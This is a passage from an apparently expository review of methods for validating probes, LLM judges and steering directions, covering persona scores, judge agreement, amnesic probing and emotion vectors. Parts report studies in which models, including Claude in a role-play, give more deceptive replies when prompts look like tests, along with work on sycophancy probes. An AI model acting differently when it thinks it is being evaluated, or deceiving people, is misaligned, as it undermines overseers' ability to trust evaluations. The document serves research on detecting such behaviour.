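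Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B. In the questionnaire, the model rates itself on 120 items, while the judge scores free-form answers.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Judge | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
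| Extraversion | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

PVNI varied least for every trait in all three models tested, although its advantage over the judge was negligible for agreeableness. The questionnaire did poorly even though its ten versions only reworded the same items, while the judge and PVNI were tested across different questions.

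### What the activations add to PVNI

Stability alone doesn't show that a score is valid. As evidence of validity, Ma and colleagues report that PVNI's five trait scores correlate with the judge's at 0.948 for Qwen and 0.990 for Llama-3-8B, and with the average of two questionnaires at 0.880 and 0.919.

The judge-scored anchors can explain most of this agreement. The next table compares Qwen's PVNI scores with the midpoints between the anchors, which are calculated without activations.

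| Trait | Low anchor | High anchor | Midpoint | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.75 | 83.35 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.25 | 42.90 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.50 | 93.40 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.25 | 36.60 |

The midpoints correlate with the judge's direct scores at 0.947, almost the same as PVNI's 0.948, and they rank the five traits in the same order. So the reported correlation would have been just as high if the activations had contained no information about personality. The anchors also account for some of the stability, because they keep Qwen's agreeableness between 80.5 and 98.5 whatever the activations are.

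A correlation over five traits is a weak test, because both models are agreeable and neither is very neurotic. Qwen's PVNI profile correlates at 0.98 with the judge's profile of Llama, higher than with the judge's profile of Qwen itself. The two methods also disagree about which model is more extraverted. The judge gives Qwen 58.8 and Llama 39.3, while PVNI gives Qwen 42.9 and Llama 51.0. Both questionnaires also score Llama higher, and the judge's score for Qwen was very unstable, so PVNI may be right, but the high correlation across traits doesn't help decide.

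The judge's errors also affect the PVNI score. If the judge scores every reply 10 points too high, both anchors rise by 10, and so does the final score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values can reflect the judge's preferences, and they limit their main claim to lower variance across prompts. In the algorithm as written, the judge also receives the prompt, which shows whether the model was instructed to show the trait. This could push the anchors further apart than the replies justify.

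Changing the prompts from English to Chinese moved the PVNI scores by less than 0.4 points, although some of the low anchors rose by about 5. Ma and colleagues attribute this stability to relative position, which they argue removes the effects of language. But the formula doesn't guarantee it, because if the anchors rise and the weight stays the same, the score rises too. For agreeableness, the score stayed the same only because the implied weight fell from 0.72 to 0.61.

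A more direct test would take little extra work. PVNI already has the model write neutral replies, but it uses only their activations. Researchers could have the judge score those replies too and check whether its scores match the interpolated ones. There is reason to expect some large gaps, since PVNI gives Llama 32.1 for neuroticism, while the judge's average for the model's free-form answers was 12.1.

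### Errors that come from the judge's instructions

The judge that mistook words such as "cold" and "sad" for evil was partly following its instructions. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the researchers first asked the judge whether a text expressed the concept, and told it that any related word was enough, even if the text made no sense. They then wrote stricter instructions for "evil", which required malicious harm or cruelty to be the dominant meaning and included sadness and wintry imagery among the examples of what not to count. This substantially reduced the false rise at low steering strengths. The researchers doubt that a continuous score alone would solve the problem, because the judge might still give loosely related words some credit.

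Using several judges helps with some errors, but not with those caused by the judging instructions. When the same researchers compared four judge models, the three trained to follow instructions gave similar results, and a small model without that training was unreliable. If the judging instructions are too permissive, capable judges may all make the same mistake.

*PERSONA* (2026), which steers models towards personality traits, repeated an experiment with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It treats their close agreement as strong evidence that its findings are objective. The agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one company's model produced the result, but it shows reliability, not validity, as *INFUSE* noted about agreement among judges in general.

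Judges' rankings also tend to agree more than their absolute scores. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemini model scored 2,070 records of AI agents at work, with the name of the model that produced each one hidden. The judges' average scores for each experimental configuration correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 on three measures, but the choice of judge still shifted the absolute scores. Comparing two models scored by the same judge is therefore safer than comparing scores from papers that used different judges.

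### Checking a judge against people

Two studies report figures of 94% and 0.94 for a judge's agreement with people, but the figures aren't equivalent. The first is accuracy, the share of labels that match. The second is a kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of replies are honest, a judge that labels everything "honest" is 90% accurate, but its kappa is 0.

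The 94% agreement comes from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, where a judge sorted steered replies into normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. The underlying counts give a kappa of about 0.91. But the judge had labeled half of the 102 replies as corrupted, and nonsense is easy to recognize. The human annotator agreed with 50 of those 51 labels and with 46 of the other 51, so agreement was about 90% on the readable replies, which matter most when measuring a concept.

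The 0.94 comes from *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge labeled replies to role-play scenarios as honest, deceptive or refusals. Two people classified 500 replies, and agreement among them and the judge was 0.94 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge had an easier task than most, because it received an honest and a deceptive sample answer for each scenario and decided which was closer to the reply. The paper describes the judge as a single OpenAI model in one place and as an ensemble of three models in another, so it is unclear which of these the people checked.

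A comparison can be flawed even when the judge labels every reply correctly. Xiong and colleagues rewrote scenarios in a more natural style to see whether models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test. The share of deceptive replies fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who wants to avoid blame for missing a deadline, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager. Claude invented technical problems in the original, as the role required, and advised the user to be honest in the rewritten version. The judge reasonably labeled the first reply deceptive and the second honest, but the model's task had changed from playing a part to giving advice, so the difference in behavior is weak evidence that it had recognized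 a test.

The choice of examples also affects what a check of the judge can show. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people checked a judge on pairs where it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs doesn't show whether the judge can rank replies it scores at 40 and 55. In a separate check on finer distinctions between kinds of evil, the judge's average F1 was 0.82. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score where 1 is perfect. If a study's conclusion depends on small differences in judged scores, people need to check the judge on differences of that size.

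### When a probe beats the written judgment

A probe can also read the judge's own activations. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They also trained linear probes to predict human grades from the activation at the last prompt token, just before the model wrote its grade. They kept all passages for a query in the same data split, so that no probe was tested on a query it had trained on, and chose each probe's layer without using the test data.

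The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured with a kappa that penalizes large errors more heavily. The second column gives the share of readable answers in which the model chose the highest grade. Human assessors gave this grade to 5.7% of the passages.

| Model | Highest grade given | Written grade, kappa | Probe, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 0.430 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
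| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 37.0% | 0.239 | 0.393 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.5% | 0.242 | 0.321 |

Bernardelle and colleagues also compared the two methods after reducing the grades to relevant or not relevant, using two different cutoffs. Across the original grades and both cutoffs, the probe did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Nine of those 12 were for Llama, Aya and Gemma, and the probe's labels for these models also usually gave a more accurate overall ranking of search systems. For the Qwen models, most differences were small compared with the variation between test sets.

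Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that a model may represent relevance more accurately than its written grades show. The results are compatible with that, but the comparison favors the probes because only the probes were trained on human grades. A model that gives high grades too often can rank the passages correctly and still have a low kappa. A probe trained on human grades learns how often the assessors use each grade, so it can avoid this error without having better information about relevance.

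A fairer comparison also fits the judge's output to the labels used to train the probe. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) does this for judges that rate summaries. The researchers trained probes on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings and used the same summaries to fit two simple models that predict those ratings from the judge's output probabilities. For fluency, this adjustment closed most of the gap between judge and probe. On 320 test summaries, the probe still agreed better with the experts than the best output-based method did in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. This is much stronger evidence that the activations contain useful information that is missing from the rating.

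Both studies used human ratings to determine whether the probe or the judge was better. If the researchers had treated the judge's written judgments as the truth, every case where the probe corrected the judge would have counted as a probe error.

### Reading a correlation

A low correlation between a probe and a judge may only mean that one of them is noisy. In measurement theory, a score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, not random error. Random errors spread out the scores without making the two instruments vary together, so they shrink the correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

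observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe × reliability of judge)

If the true correlation is 0.8, the probe's reliability is 0.5 and the judge's is 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.51. Even if the probe and the judge measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be only about 0.63.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. The highest correlation in Heidari and colleagues' study of test awareness was just under 0.19. With the same reliabilities, the estimated true correlation would be about 0.30. That is still weak, so measurement noise of this size wouldn't explain the disagreement between their probe and their judge.

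The correction needs reliability estimates that account for variation across judge instructions and contrasting prompts, because repeating a single set-up overstates reliability, as it did in Kishore's simulation. The formula also assumes that the two instruments' errors are unrelated. A shared error can raise the correlation between the instruments, and the correction will then raise it further.

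A high correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's can mislead when the data combine very different prompts. Suppose researchers collect four replies from a model told to be candid and four from the same model told to flatter. The probe and the judge each score every reply from 0 to 10.

| Instruction | Scores (probe, judge) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Be candid | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | 0 |
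| Flatter the user | (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9) | 0 |
| All eight replies | | 0.9 |

The probe and the judge both distinguish the two instructions, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.9. But among replies given under the same instruction, the probe score does not predict how flattering the judge will find a reply. The probe could therefore be poor at finding the most flattering replies in ordinary conversations. Combining replies steered at different strengths can also produce a correlation that may not hold at any single strength, because stronger steering may raise both scores.

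A similar problem affects Xiong and colleagues' evidence that their probe predicts behavior. They generated seven rewrites of each scenario and kept the one the probe scored as most like ordinary use. In several models, larger increases in the probe score were associated with more switches from deception to honesty or refusal, but a rewrite that turned role-play into a request for advice could have caused both. The probe also used only Llama's activations, so for Claude, Gemini and the three OpenAI models, its score reflected the prompt, not the state of the model that answered.

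Researchers should therefore report the correlation within each condition as well as the overall one. Even a good probe can correlate poorly with the judge within a condition. If an instruction makes every reply about equally flattering, most of the remaining variation may be noise. A better test uses prompts that leave the model free to flatter or not, with several replies to each.

### Designing a fair comparison

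A comparison between a probe and a judge should give both instruments the same evidence and test them against people:

1. Decide what the claim is about before looking at any scores. For a claim about behavior, human labels of the output are the standard, and the judge stands in for them where people can't label everything.
2. Score the same replies with both instruments. If the probe reads the prompt and the judge reads the reply, the comparison tests prediction, and the paper should describe it that way.
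3. Hide the experimental condition from the judge. It shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, whether anyone steered that model or what the probe score was. Replies should appear in random order.
4. Use a judge that didn't label the probe's training data or help to choose its layer, preferably one from a different model family.
5. Have at least two people label a sample without seeing either score. Report how well they agree with each other, and then how well each instrument agrees with them for each kind of reply.
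6. If the probe learned from human labels, use the same labels to adjust the judge's scores. Test both instruments on new prompts.

With 200 randomly chosen replies labeled by people and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. But if only 5% of the replies are deceptive, the sample will contain about ten of them, too few to estimate reliably how often the judge misses deception. Researchers can add more replies that the probe or the judge scores highly, as long as they give these replies less weight when estimating overall accuracy.

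People should also reread the replies where the probe's and the judge's scores differ most. Suppose a sycophancy probe scores a reply high and the judge scores it low. The readers may find flattery that the judge missed, or they may find that the probe responded to the model agreeing with a user who was right. If they find neither, the model may have had a sycophantic tendency that it didn't express, but the text can't confirm this. Researchers should report such cases as unresolved, not as discoveries by the probe.

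## Testing whether the measured direction affects behavior

A probe can agree with human readers about every reply even if the direction it measures plays no part in producing those replies. To test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, researchers change the activations along it and observe what the model does. Adding the direction tests whether more of it is sufficient to produce the behavior, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

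Suppose a team has a sycophancy direction. To test whether it is sufficient to produce sycophancy, they add it to the activations while the model answers mistaken users, and count how often the model agrees with the mistake. To test whether it is necessary, they project it out of the activations and count again. Both edits determine the probe's score in advance, so the team has to count sycophantic answers from the replies instead.

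Neither test is conclusive alone. Pushing the model's activations far enough along the direction can produce flattery through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, so a successful push doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. And if the model also holds the same information elsewhere, it can keep flattering after the direction is removed, even if it had been using that direction before.

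### Controls for the push

Adding almost any large vector changes what a model writes, so comparing steered replies only with unsteered ones isn't enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe to steer an OLMo model towards or away from a category labeled "social", and also steered it with a random direction. At a high strength, the random direction alone lowered the social measure by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with the random direction, steering towards the category raised the measure by 33.9 points and steering away lowered it by 24.9. Compared with unsteered text, the changes were +26.1 and −32.7, which would make steering away look like the stronger effect. The paper used only one random direction, and another might have shifted the measure differently.

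*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared real steering directions with random ones of equal length, using 20 random directions for each of 109 steering set-ups. The set-ups covered seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose between two answers, one of which showed the behavior. The real directions shifted the probability of that answer the intended way by an average of 0.124, while the random ones had almost no average effect. Average effects were also near zero for directions built from shuffled labels, and for random directions scaled to disturb the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did.

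The second of these controls is stricter than matching length, because two pushes of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that random directions are nearly at right angles to the target, which makes them easy to beat, while shuffled directions often keep much of it. Shuffling reverses pairs at random, as Noël did for the content-free directions. This cancels most of what the pairs have in common and most of what differs between them, but rescaling the small remainder to full length can restore much of the real direction. In Qwen3-14B, 25.3% of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Every shuffled direction that beat the real direction's average effect had a cosine above 0.80, so it was largely the same direction. Researchers who use shuffled controls should therefore report these cosines.

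An effect on a model's choice between two answers may not appear in its open-ended replies, as Pres and colleagues found with corrigibility. Raj had a language model rate free-form replies from 0 to 4, with no information about which model wrote each reply or whether that model was steered.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
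| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, as it would if steering simply made the models less accurate. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems also fell by an average of 10 points, even though Raj had chosen the steering strengths to protect scores on three other benchmarks. Nobody checked the judge against human raters, and each behavior had only 24 prompts, so the small differences in the table are uncertain.

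The size of the push is also worth reporting. When Gao and colleagues solved for the push that would drive their probe's output to its target, the median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4 depending on the setting, but the largest was 249. Such extreme pushes could easily ruin the text, but a success rate based on the probe's output doesn't show how large they were.

### The removal test

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the removal test because a probe's accuracy couldn't tell them whether a model used what the probe had found. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, and asked whether it relied on grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Their procedure has four steps:

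1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project out the directions the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and project out its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

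| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
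| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing information about grammatical relations causes the largest drop in accuracy, from 94% to 7%. This is weak evidence that BERT uses that information, because removing 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional activations does nearly as much damage. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger. The probe identified phrase boundaries well above chance, yet removing that information did not reduce accuracy.

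Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries are a counterexample to the inference that a model uses whatever a probe can read. Even that result depends on the set-up. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. BERT may also have used the boundaries in earlier layers, which a test at the last layer can't detect.

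Removing a property from a model's representations can also remove other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the second edit had also destroyed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. Neither method guarantees that nonlinear traces are gone, so a model that still behaves as before may be using them.

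### Readable directions that fail to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested how reading and steering develop during training, using Pythia models of six sizes, each saved at eight stages, on four families of tasks. In each case, Xun trained a probe to read a target variable from the activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations. Xun measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative, and compared that change with the effect of adding random directions of equal length.

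The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps onwards. Steering along the measured direction was indistinguishable from steering along a random one in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved answers the wrong way. The only positive result was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. With the threshold Xun used, about two of 48 results would stand out by chance, so this one may well be luck. Xun writes in the subtitle that representations become readable before they become causal. The probe results support the first part, but there is little evidence that the directions ever became causal, and no model had one that worked at the end of training.

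Early in training, the largest model's own answers had an AUROC of only 0.524, so it could hardly do the task. A near-perfect probe in such a model is probably detecting features of the prompt, and there is no reason to expect those features to control an answer that the model can't yet work out. The steering tests could also have missed small real effects. In the two largest models, a random push typically moved the answer score by about 0.03, more than the largest average effect of any probe direction in the study (0.016).

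Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, asked whether a probe that detects errors can help correct them. The errors came from medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60% of attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a small but statistically reliable improvement over the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind.

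Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with such directions, and none reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The version aimed at specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The steering was strong enough to have an effect, since it changed 38 to 56% of the answers in repeat runs. The same method also successfully steered refusals, which shows that the code worked.

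Removing the "error" direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, with 131 answers corrected and 177 made wrong. Across ten random removals, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points. The "error" direction largely coincides with a more general one that separates right answers from wrong ones. It may therefore overlap with computations the model needs, or correct reasoning may itself depend on it, and Liu's data are not enough to tell which. A small nonlinear network trained on the same labels raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure of fixed linear interventions doesn't rule out correction by other means.

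The mismatch is clearest where one direction steers the model well and another, which works better as a probe, does not. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and one to answer in plain prose. The model followed the developer in only about 10% of conflicts. Simple programs checked which instruction each reply obeyed, so the outcome didn't depend on a judge.

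At its best layer, a covariance-adjusted probe predicted the winner with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each outcome). A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the wording style and which side gave which instruction reached 80%. The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts and generated 768 replies for each setting.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Share of replies that followed the developer |
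|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Covariance-adjusted probe, the best separator | 0.156 |
| Average of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict | 0.530 |

At the same strength, the probes for the four individual conflicts reached between 0.11 and 0.26, while the average of their directions reached 0.395. The average may work better because it keeps what the four directions share and cancels what is specific to each.

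These shares count only coherent replies. At one setting with another probe, the raw figure had risen to 0.276, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops that the checking program could not sensibly score. Filtering them out is right, but a share should then always be reported with the number of replies remaining. The average direction also failed completely in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side, so the 0.530 figure combines cases of near-total success with cases of total failure.

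### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mostly found tasks where steering worked but the answer was not readable, the opposite of what Nadaf had expected. The study covered six models and 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A steering direction was the average activation for prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average for prompts without examples. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%.

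Nadaf used the logit lens to look for the answer inside the unsteered model. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. Nadaf counted the answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring words more than 10% of the time at any layer.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

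In the most striking of the ten cases, steering a Llama model at layer 4 made it name the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

The logit lens is a narrow test because it reads only information already in the form that the output step uses. When Nadaf trained a small neural network to read the answer instead, it succeeded in five of the ten cases. Following Hewitt and Liang's control, Nadaf required each network to beat a copy trained on shuffled answers. For naming an object's color, for example, the networks seemed to succeed in 82 to 88% of cases, but the shuffled copies did at least as well because there are few common colors.

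In the other five cases, the steering direction specifies the task, such as naming a capital, and the later layers work out the answer. When Nadaf applied the output step to the directions themselves, the results were meaningless word fragments, even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate. The lens, however, is used to read the answer, so these cases don't show that a model can be steered by information it lacks. A fairer test of whether steering can succeed when reading fails would try to read the task instead.

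### Why the best probe isn't the best lever

Any consistent difference between two groups of examples makes a probe more accurate, even if it is a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use. The earlier four-reply example shows how this affects steering. The sycophantic replies had activations (6, 6) and (2, 6), and the candid replies had (1, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose that later layers use only the first number to determine how far the reply sides with the user, and that the second number only indicates that the user has made a doubtful claim.

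The table compares three directions of length one. Separation is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column shows how much a push of length one along each direction changes the measure of behavior.

| Direction | Separation | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares classifier, (0.18, 0.98) | 6.0 | 0.18 |
| Difference of means, (0.6, 0.8) | 4.9 | 0.60 |
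| First number only, (1, 0) | 2.1 | 1.00 |

The order of the two directions reverses. The classifier gives the first number little weight, so pushing along its direction mostly changes the second number, which has no effect on the reply. Removing the directions gives a similar result. For the reply at (6, 6), projecting out the classifier's direction lowers the first number only to 4.7, while projecting out the difference of means lowers it to about 1.

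In real models, a direction that detects a property well can be relatively weak at steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a series of directions, running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means, for both probing and steering in three models. Steering effects were compared at an equal side effect on neutral sentences, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means.

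In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The size of the gap is less reliable. For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the difference of means, but when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, the direction at one fixed point near the probing end had only 22 to 54% of that effect.

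Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some directions have so little effect. For a small push, they show that the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately a product of three factors:

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity measures how much the push changes the model's output scores at all.
- Responsiveness measures how much room the concept's words have to gain or lose. It is low when they are almost impossible in the context, or almost certain.
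- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in output scores and whether each word belongs to the concept. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

In four models, most of the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only a subspace of 128 directions with a strong downstream effect. In the example above, this is like restricting the classifier to the first number. These probes steered better than ordinary ones, with a median improvement of 17% to 118% depending on the model, while typical accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, they often steered no better than a plain difference of means, so there is little reason to train one just for steering.

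All three factors depend on the context. Low responsiveness cut the effect of a push by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The direction that best promoted a concept in one context usually had a cosine below 0.2 with the best direction in another. A sycophancy direction may therefore fail on prompts where flattery would be absurd, even if it works on prompts where the model is already likely to flatter. A fair test needs prompts on which the model could plausibly either show the behavior or not.

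### Indicators and levers

A direction that fails to steer a model may still be a valid indicator of its behavior. Similarly, warming a thermometer's bulb by hand raises the reading without warming the room, but that is no evidence against the thermometer.

Liu found a practical use for such an indicator. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five standard uncertainty measures. When the model declined to answer the 40% of questions with the lowest probe scores, its accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. This modest gain did not require influencing the model's reasoning.

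The thermometer analogy is limited because physics ties the liquid in a thermometer to the temperature, while a probe may depend on a correlation that happened to hold in its training examples. If the direction plays no part in producing the behavior, that correlation can break without the behavior changing. A probe that fails the causal tests therefore needs especially good evidence from new kinds of data and from edits that change only a nuisance feature. The analogy also can't support the claim that a representation causes the model to flatter people, because a thermometer measures the temperature without controlling it.

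A direction can steer a behavior well and still measure it poorly. The difference of means steered truthfulness well, but as a probe it could be little better than chance, because activations vary along it for many reasons besides truth. Steering avoids this problem because it adds the same vector to every reply, but a score has to compare replies that differ in those other ways. Likewise, an emotion vector that makes a model write sadly doesn't necessarily measure sadness in its ordinary replies.

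Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is labeled correctly. When Raj steered one behavior and measured another, the second often changed too. Suppose a "sycophancy" direction makes a model more agreeable in general. Adding it would make the model side with mistaken users more often, and removing it would have the opposite effect, so the direction would pass both causal tests. But when used to score unsteered replies, it would also give high sycophancy scores to a model that agrees with users who are right.

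## Scoring states that the output may not show: emotions and self-reports

Probe scores would be most useful when a model's output can't settle whether the model is in a given state, but that is also when they are hardest to validate. If a probe gives a high distress score while the model writes calmly, the model could be hiding distress or the probe could be wrong, and the reply would look the same either way.

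Researchers studying lies can at least establish beforehand what the model believes. They can't do this for emotions, so the best they can do is test a probe on cases where they know the right answer, then argue that it also works on cases where they don't. The tests support that argument only if the probe could have failed them.

Scoring a model's emotions with a probe also requires a clear claim about what the score measures. Anthropic's researchers study what they call functional emotions, meaning behavior that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and is driven by an internal representation of that emotion. They do not claim that their results show whether a model feels anything.

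### Emotion vectors made from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built emotion probes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four steps:

1. Have Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion.
2. Average the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
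3. Average these over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average across emotions.
4. Find the main axes along which activations vary on emotionally neutral texts, and project them out of the result.

They added the last step because features unrelated to emotion sometimes moved the scores. Their broad findings were the same without it.

The labels for these probes come from the prompts that produced the stories. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to confirm the content, but the stories still reflect how Claude portrays each emotion. A high score on more stories of the same kind would be weak evidence that the probes are valid, so the study relies on other tests.

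| Test | What the researchers compared the scores with | Independent of the stories? |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from other text collections | Their own reading of the top-scoring passages | The texts are, but the probe selected the passages |
| Twelve scenarios that don't name the emotion | The emotion each scenario should evoke | Yes |
| Different doses in a fixed sentence | The danger of the dose | Yes |
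| Similarities between the vectors | People's ratings of emotion words | Yes, but word meanings could explain a match |
| Choices between activities | The model's choices | Yes, but harmful content could explain a match |
| Choices under steering | The change in the model's choices | Yes |

In the other text collections, which included web documents and chat logs, the highest-scoring passages showed the expected emotions, so the vectors respond to more than the style of Claude's stories. But reading only the top passages doesn't show how many emotional passages the probe scores low, and the readers knew which emotion they were looking for.

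The twelve scenarios are user messages. In one, the user's dog died that morning and the user doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. Sofroniew and colleagues scored the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and the matching emotions stood out. The test resembles Keeman's, which used scenes free of emotion words, but some of these messages contain strong hints such as "I feel terrible" and "I want to scream". All twelve also raised the "loving" score, probably because Claude was about to reply with sympathy.

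The dose test controls the wording much better. A user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and want help getting more, and only the number of milligrams changes. In later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than for 1,000 mg, but there was no clear difference in early layers. A probe that responded only to emotional vocabulary or the user's stated mood would have given both messages the same score.

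The similarities between the vectors are less informative. The vectors' main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are, and another axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure.

### From scores to choices and actions

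To connect the vectors with behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which come from chess and predict how often one side wins from the gap between the two scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

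They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and read the probes on the words describing that activity. Across the activities, the "blissful" score correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These are two of 171 probes, but luck can't explain correlations this large. If none of the probes were related to preference, the highest of the 171 correlations across 64 activities would typically be only about 0.3.

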